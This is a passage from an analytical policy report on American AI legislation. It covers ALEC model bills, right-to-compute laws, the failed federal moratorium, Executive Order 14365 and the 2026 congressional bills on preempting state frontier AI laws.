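| Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | Creates an advisory office and lets companies test products under relaxed rules | Utah's 2024 law |
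| Resolution on free-market solutions | Favours markets and existing law over new AI rules | – |

The anti-discrimination act would not help the job applicants in the hiring example, because the employer would still have no duty to look for a gap. The deepfake acts have been in ALEC's library since 2023. At least 46 states now have deepfake laws, but Virginia acted four years before ALEC, and few legislators needed persuading.

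The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group for lower taxes, says in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it wrote the tax act and that ALEC's members adopted it in July 2025. The act would forbid taxes on the computing power used for AI, extra taxes on AI subscriptions, and different treatment of income from AI. It would also stop states from taxing AI services as telecommunications unless they taxed similar software the same way.

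The act might not have blocked New York's robot tax. That bill would have put a surcharge on companies that replaced workers with "machinery, artificial intelligence algorithms, or computer applications", so it did not single out AI. The fee that New York will charge frontier developers comes closer to the kind of tax the act would bar, although a court might not regard a regulatory fee as a tax. No state had enacted the model when Americans for Prosperity published its *AI Policy Reform Playbook*.

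At its July 2026 meeting, ALEC approved four more technology models, two of which bear on AI. One is a bill on AI in mental health care that would require transparency, set a liability standard, protect health data and give a safe harbour to developers that follow responsible practices. The other is a statement of principles on data centres, which opposes bans and moratoria but calls for the companies that drive up electricity costs to pay them. Of the remaining two models, one would fund police units that investigate internet crimes against children, and the other would stop state courts from enforcing foreign penalties on speech that American law protects.

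The mental health bill shows that ALEC will accept new duties on AI companies when the duties concern a specific use of AI. It objects to rules on the technology itself, which the right to compute is meant to prevent.

### The campaign and its critics

The groups backing right-to-compute bills divided the work much as Hertel-Fernandez described. ALEC supplied a model text, and its lobbying arm wrote to New Hampshire senators on the day of their hearing. The Ohio Legislature lists the Buckeye Institute, the Abundance Institute and the state Chamber of Commerce as witnesses in favour. Americans for Prosperity argues that the law would attract entrepreneurs and investors to a state.

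Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute made the fullest case for these laws in an article for the State Policy Network. They argue that lawful computing should be unrestricted by default, that government should punish harmful conduct instead of regulating tools, and that existing laws already cover most harms. ALEC Action, ALEC's lobbying arm, likewise argued in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) that the law is "not a carveout" for companies that do harm.

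The argument from existing law works well for fraud, where a prosecutor can act after the event, but less well for the dangers that frontier AI laws address, because a lawsuit after a mass-casualty attack comes too late. Barkley and Chinault also warn that a family could need special approval to run its home server, and say that California's SB 1047 moved in this direction. They acknowledge that the bill's thresholds covered only the largest developers, but fear the precedent. A home computer that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need about 32,000 years to reach SB 1047's threshold.

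Critics worry most about the bills' effect on cities. LSSC objects that the bills set a very high legal standard for almost any local action that restricts AI. Supporters want local restrictions to face that standard. In *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026), the libertarian Reason Foundation welcomed the bill as a way for companies to challenge burdensome measures, such as data-centre moratoria. It also asked legislators to narrow the nuisance exception so that a town could not approve a data centre and then declare it a nuisance after the next election.

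The ride-hailing laws explicitly denied cities the power to act. Most right-to-compute bills leave cities that power but expose them to lawsuits when they use it. Virginia's bill would bar local rules on companies that use AI, apart from ordinary zoning, noise and safety rules, and would also let anyone whose rights a government violates sue for damages and legal fees. A small city might withdraw a rule it could have defended because it could not afford to lose in court.

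Right-to-compute laws could also affect children's safety laws. NetChoice, the trade association that has sued to block age-check laws, testified for New Hampshire's bill and praised its "strict scrutiny standard". The bill's list of compelling interests mentions minors only in connection with deepfakes and other synthetic content. The list is open-ended, so a state with such a law could still defend an age check. But NetChoice now has to persuade judges to apply strict scrutiny, and the statute would require them to.

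### Can a legislature bind the next one?

An ordinary statute can bind cities and state agencies but not a later legislature, which can repeal it by a simple majority or pass a conflicting law. If a court cannot reconcile the two laws, the later one normally prevails.

Montana's act appears to go further, since it covers "any law" from any branch of state government. *The Right to Compute*, a supportive essay from Appleseed AI, interprets the act as requiring the legislature itself to justify restrictions on AI with evidence. But legislators who wanted the safety-report rule could add a sentence exempting it from the act, and the developer would then have to rely on the constitution. The act declares that the state constitution's guarantees "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to use technology, but courts decide what a constitution means, so a judge could ignore the declaration.

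Montana's act could still matter if later legislators forgot about it. In 1993 Congress passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, an ordinary statute that sets a similar test for federal rules that burden religion. In 2014 the Supreme Court used it to excuse some employers from covering contraceptives under the 2010 health care law, which Congress had not exempted from the 1993 act. The 1993 act expressly applies to later statutes unless they opt out. Montana's act has no such clause, so the state's courts would have less reason to apply it to later laws.

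Ohio's bill avoids most of this problem because its definition of a state agency excludes the general assembly. It would still forbid agencies to "enforce" any law that fails the test, so a developer could argue that the legislature was free to pass a reporting rule but that no agency could enforce it. A court would probably favour the later and more specific statute.

Ammon and two colleagues proposed an amendment to New Hampshire's constitution in January 2025, two weeks before Zolnikov introduced Montana's bill. It provided that "the right of individuals to use computation resources shall not be infringed", according to FastDemocracy's *CACR 6* (2025). Three-fifths of each chamber and then two-thirds of voters must approve an amendment in New Hampshire, and undoing one takes the same majorities. CACR 6 did not list compelling interests, so judges would have had to work out the exceptions,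 and legislators who disliked the result could not have corrected it with a statute.

A House committee rejected the amendment 17 to 0 in November 2025, and the House killed it on January 7, 2026, the same day that HB 1124 formally began its passage. The House passed HB 1124 two months later. Members may simply have preferred a text with written exceptions, but HB 1124 was also a limit they could repeal, unlike the amendment.

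This problem has not yet come up with Montana's law. The state's legislature meets in odd-numbered years, so a new group of legislators will first be able to follow, amend or ignore the act in January 2027.

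## Attempts in Washington to override state AI laws

Many supporters of right-to-compute laws, which each restrain a single state, also want the federal government to restrain all fifty. Congress rejected this idea twice in 2025, and President Trump then tried to achieve part of it by executive order. In 2026 two House members, one from each party, proposed federal rules for AI developers in exchange for limits on the states. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals.

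### The learning period

In 2004, when private companies were planning to fly tourists into space, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating passengers' safety on board, except in response to accidents, until the industry had more experience. Congress has kept extending this ban, which people in the industry call the "learning period".

In 2024 Adam Thierer of R Street proposed a learning period for AI, in which Congress would hold off on new federal agencies and licences for AI and block state laws that got in the way of a national market. He had testified to Congress on AI and economic growth that June (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer, 2024). In December he complained on a podcast, *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024), that the task force, chaired by California Republican Jay Obernolte,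 had paid too little attention to the states.

On April 3, 2025, Thierer sent the proposal to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, in a submission titled *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer 2025). Less than six weeks later, the committee put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into its part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the Republicans' main tax and budget bill. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Thierer lists an article he wrote for Lawfare calling for preemption, dated two days before the committee released its text.

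These documents show that the idea reached the right committee at the right time, but not who wrote the ban. In *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, the Consumer Choice Center, a free-market group that supported the ban, credited Thierer with explaining the need for it, not with drafting it. The ban also covered only the states, whereas the 2024 proposal would have restrained federal regulators too. Companies wanted much the same thing, and OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI bills. R Street's influence is therefore better documented here than on ride-hailing, but much less well than ALEC's influence on Oklahoma's self-driving law, which repeats the wording of ALEC's model bill.

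### The ten-year ban

The committee's text would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and any frontier AI law.

It spared "generally applicable" laws, but experts have reached little agreement on what that phrase covers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. A fraud statute clearly qualifies because it applies whether or not the fraud involves AI, while SB 53 clearly does not because it singles out AI. Illinois's 2024 amendment on hiring falls in between. Its ban on discriminatory results restates ordinary civil rights law, but its requirement that employers tell workers when they use AI applies only to AI.

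The House passed the budget bill by one vote in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it and would have voted no. Thomas Murt, the Pennsylvania legislator with 72 copied bills, had also backed text he had not read.

Senate rules keep provisions with no real effect on the budget out of such bills, so Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Texas had just passed its own AI law, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that officials there worried the threat of losing funds would stop them from passing more. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called the provision "federal overreach". Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it.

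Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz that exempted some laws on artists and children. She then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the ban, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because the ban was bound to lose once the compromise had collapsed, and Cruz himself voted against it.

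Cruz promised in September to revive the ban. In November he and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add it to the annual defence bill, as *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) and others reported. On December 2 Scalise gave up, conceding that the defence bill was not the "best place" for it.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both defeats to the lack of a serious federal standard to replace the state rules. The Center for American Progress (2025) points out that a moratorium only pauses the states' authority and need not supply federal rules. To support the 2025 proposals, legislators who worried about AI would therefore have had to accept ten years without rules in most of the country.

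### The split among conservatives

The ban failed because Republicans, who controlled both chambers in 2025, disagreed about it. The US Chamber of Commerce and free-market institutes such as R Street supported it, while family-policy groups opposed it. The Institute for Family Studies and its allies had spent three years getting states to pass children's online laws, and the ban could have stopped them from doing the same for chatbots. Before the defence bill, Adams (2025) warned in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the new language might make many state child-protection laws moot.

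Other conservatives object to federal preemption on any subject. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, criticised Trump's order, and Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter" in June 2026. Trump's advisers have offered to exempt laws protecting children, which might win over the family groups but would not address Roy's objection.

This disagreement exists within ALEC, because companies fund it and state legislators make up its board. Free-market advocates answer the federalism objection by arguing that the Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce. Thierer describes AI as "interstate algorithmic commerce", and on that view a state oversteps when it regulates a nationwide product. ALEC takes a different approach in its model bills. A legislature that passes its Right to Compute Act limits how it and the cities below it can regulate, so companies get lighter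 rules without any state giving up power to Washington.

This is consistent with federalism but slow, since only Montana has enacted such a law. A federal ban would be faster, but it would limit the laws ALEC's own members could pass. The 2025 text would probably have blocked the bill on AI in mental health care that ALEC approved a year later, because that bill puts new duties on developers.

### What a patchwork costs

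Supporters of preemption mainly argue that state AI laws are costly. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer counted over 1,000 AI measures pending across the country and predicted "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". He expected fewer new businesses and less investment. In testimony to a House subcommittee, he also warned of a "Sacramento Effect", in which California sets policy for everyone.

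The count is of bills, most of which fail, and many AI bills only set up task forces, which cost companies little.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, according to S&P Global (2025). This is the largest figure in the debate, and the association is funded by companies that would benefit from the pause.

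The figure refers to federal savings, not to what companies spend on compliance. The federal government does not spend anything like $60 billion a year on the effects of state AI rules, so most of the saving would presumably have to come from taxes on a larger economy. Federal taxes take about 17 percent of national income, so the economy would have to be about $350 billion a year larger, or more than 1 percent, simply because states had not regulated AI. That is a lot to expect from blocking laws that mostly require notices and safety plans.

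In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which technology companies help to fund, estimated that fifty different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. About 20 states have passed comprehensive privacy laws, and most of these follow one of a few templates, so a company that complies with the strictest is close to complying with the rest. Critics of model bills dislike this copying between states, but it reduces the cost of having many laws.

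The frontier AI laws have converged in the same way. Hiring software is a better example of a patchwork, because Illinois, Texas and Colorado each regulate it differently. A small vendor that sells in all three needs legal advice on each state's law, and no $500 million revenue threshold protects it.

Opponents of a ban answer that national uniformity is worth little if it means having no rules. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told The Texas Tribune that new concerns about jobs or online safety would arise over ten years and that states had to be able to respond. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* adds that state laws have changed business practices and given other policymakers early models. One 2026 bill in Congress supports the point about models, since it contains parts of SB 53 almost word for word.

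### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, nine days after the defence-bill attempt failed. The order directed federal agencies to work against state AI laws in several ways. The deadlines and results come mostly from *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), by a lawyer at TechFreedom, a technology think tank that broadly favours a federal standard.

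| Agency | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Form a task force to sue states | Formed on January 9, 2026; joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws by March 11 | No list by late June |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states on the list | No policy notice by late June |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a disclosure standard that overrides state laws | Waiting for Commerce's list in June |
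| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Missed the March deadline; proposed a statement on July 1 |
| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law | Published a framework on March 20 |

An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law, and an agency can override state law only with power that Congress has given it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this argument against each federal attempt to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

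The broadband condition applies to what remains of a $42 billion programme after states have paid to build their networks. Congress created the programme in 2021 and did not make it depend on states' AI laws. In 2025 the Senate rejected a similar condition 99 to 1, which makes it hard to argue that Congress had already authorised one.

The FTC's more inventive theory relies on the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The administration argues that if a state makes a company alter an accurate AI output, for instance to avoid a discriminatory result, the state is requiring deception. In its July proposal, the FTC applied this argument to laws like Colorado's and said federal law overrides them where the two conflict. But a company that tells its customers about an adjustment is not deceiving them. Colorado had also repealed its requirement that companies prevent algorithmic discrimination seven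 weeks before the proposal. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law, and a policy statement would not bind the courts.

The litigation task force has done the most, though Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on its validity. Jung doubts that lawsuits can go much further. Each one challenges a single law, and in Colorado the department relied on xAI as the plaintiff. Cases that the department brings alone will be harder.

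The order may still work as a threat. A governor deciding whether to sign an AI bill must now consider the risk of a federal lawsuit and the loss of broadband money. Hochul was deciding on the RAISE Act when Trump signed the order. But she had already sent legislators her weaker draft, and Illinois passed a stricter law five months later.

### Would the Illinois act survive in court?

Without a new statute, the task force has to persuade judges that existing law forbids what a state has done. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is a good test case because it requires a yearly outside audit, the heaviest duty in any of the three frontier laws, and the leading developers are based outside Illinois.

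Congress has not expressly barred state AI safety laws, so the task force would have to show that federal law preempts the Illinois act by implication. It could argue that federal rules already fill the field (*field preemption*) or that the act conflicts with them or obstructs their aims (*conflict preemption*). Both arguments look weak, because federal safety reviews of frontier models are voluntary and a company can take part in one and still hire an auditor under the Illinois act. If federal officials made some test results secret, the auditor might not be able to see them, but a judge could suspend that part of the duty and keep the rest.

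Jung thinks a Senate bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell to support voluntary federal standards could let agencies occupy the whole field, but past cases make this doubtful. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a Coast Guard decision not to require propeller guards did not block a state lawsuit over a boat that lacked one. Voluntary AI standards would leave states at least as much room to apply their own laws.

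The order also relies on the Commerce Clause, as Andreessen Horowitz did against the California and New York proposals. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), on California's pig-housing rule, which applies to pork from any state. The producers argued that the rule in effect regulated farms in other states, such as Iowa, but all nine justices refused to hold that a state law is invalid merely because it has effects outside the state.

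The justices divided over a second test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden, but one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, believed that judges could not weigh dollars against the moral value of treating pigs better, so the producers lost by five votes to four.

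That division makes AI laws a little more vulnerable than the result suggests. Preventing deaths and property damage is a more measurable benefit than animal welfare, so a majority might be willing to do the weighing if the Illinois act were challenged.

The act would probably still pass. It treats developers alike wherever they are based, so it does not favour local firms, which is what courts treat most severely. If the yearly audit cost $5 million, it would take 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.025 percent for one with revenue of $20 billion. The benefits to people in Illinois are uncertain, but the challenger would have to prove that the burden clearly outweighs them. A challenge would be stronger if states demanded incompatible audits, for example if California insisted on auditors it had approved and Illinois refused to accept their work.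 Developers could also challenge the compelled disclosure under the First Amendment, though the outcome would be as uncertain as in the age-check cases.

### The Great American AI Act

The White House went back to Congress because these legal theories were weak. Its March framework asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Blackburn, who had moved to strike the 2025 ban, drafted a bill that would override state laws that conflicted with its own rules. This suggests that she had objected to the ban because it offered nothing in return.

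Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), an analysis of the bill by a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, she was persuaded by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026. On June 4, the two of them and two more members from each party published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act.

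The draft would have copied much of the states' approach. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would examine them, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They would keep their generally applicable laws, common-law remedies (the ordinary right to sue over an injury), and rules on how people deploy and use AI.

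Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, describing them as "federalized". The draft would also override California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers to summarise their training data, and part of a law on watermarks. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the Illinois act would survive, but Trahan's document and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) contradict this.

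Bullock thinks the bar would have reached much further. For example, a state law forbidding companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm concerns a product in use, which the draft leaves to the states. But if a company could comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as regulating development, because the draft's definition of development includes training.

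Bullock relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and California tried to get around this by banning the sale of meat from animals that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated. Bullock expects the draft to override the Texas AI act and Colorado's 2026 replacement law, and perhaps many state laws on children's chatbots.

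Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". The heads of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no". NetChoice objected to the audits, which it feared would expose trade secrets. The House Democrats' commission on AI refused to treat the draft as a basis for talks, and Anthropic asked that any preemption be narrow. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

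Bullock, who wanted Congress to act, gave the best argument for the draft's federal rules. In Illinois, companies choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient, and the state has no explicit power to set detailed rules for auditors. The Commerce Department could license auditors and set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. That would deal with companies such as xAI, whose published framework complies with California's law even though Bullock calls it "barebones". He still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good, mainly because it would also block stricter state laws that might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029.

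A three-year measure might also last much longer. In 1998, Congress banned state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23, 2026, the week the Hugging Face break-in became public. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the break-in as a reason to support the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The table's information on the July bill comes from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

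| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would bar | Any "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| For how long | Three years | No end date in the summary |
| Left to states | General laws, rules on deployment and use | The same, plus laws protecting minors and rules on state purchasing |
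| Who faces the fullest checks | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, measured over three years |

This comes close to what Bullock had called a reasonable compromise, in which Congress overrides only the state laws it replaces. The replacement is stronger in some ways. A company that broke the rules for 30 days could owe $30 million, while SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate, a question the Illinois audit does not test.

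The bill would also give Commerce an emergency power that no state has, to suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last 45 days and then be extended by 90 days at a time, and the developer could contest it in court. This would revive part of what Wiener wanted in SB 1047, though only for imminent dangers. The power would also replace improvised measures such as the export controls that the department used in June to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model.

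The clause on state laws is less clear than its sponsors suggest. It forbids "new substantive obligations" on developers. The summary says the clause targets the three existing frontier laws, but a court could read "new" as covering only laws passed later. The effect on California's November proposals is also uncertain. A state requirement for independent monitors inside laboratories looks like third-party auditing, which the bill would reserve to the federal government. An emergency shutdown rule falls outside the three barred subjects, so California could argue that it was free to adopt one.

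### After the midterms

The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in September that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's larger dangers before the November elections. Any bill that has not passed by early January expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

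Democrats won control of both chambers and take over in January 2027. On November 19 Trahan published a new version of the plan that would make the federal rules a minimum and allow more protective state laws. The Clean Air Act is a precedent, since it sets national standards and mostly lets states go further.

A federal floor would probably satisfy many of the Democrats and safety groups who rejected the June draft, since Illinois could keep its audit and New York its 72-hour deadline. But it would not give companies the single standard that preemption was meant to provide, and Obernolte would have little to offer other Republicans. Judges or officials would also have to decide which law protected people more. If New York required faster reports and the federal law covered more kinds of incident, each would be stricter in one respect.

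The elections changed who writes the bill more than what can pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that leaves state rules standing. A bill barring stricter state rules would struggle to win enough Democrats, while one setting only a national minimum would need Republican votes and the president's signature. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard. New York's amended act and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins, so the largest developers will already be complying with three state laws when negotiations resume.
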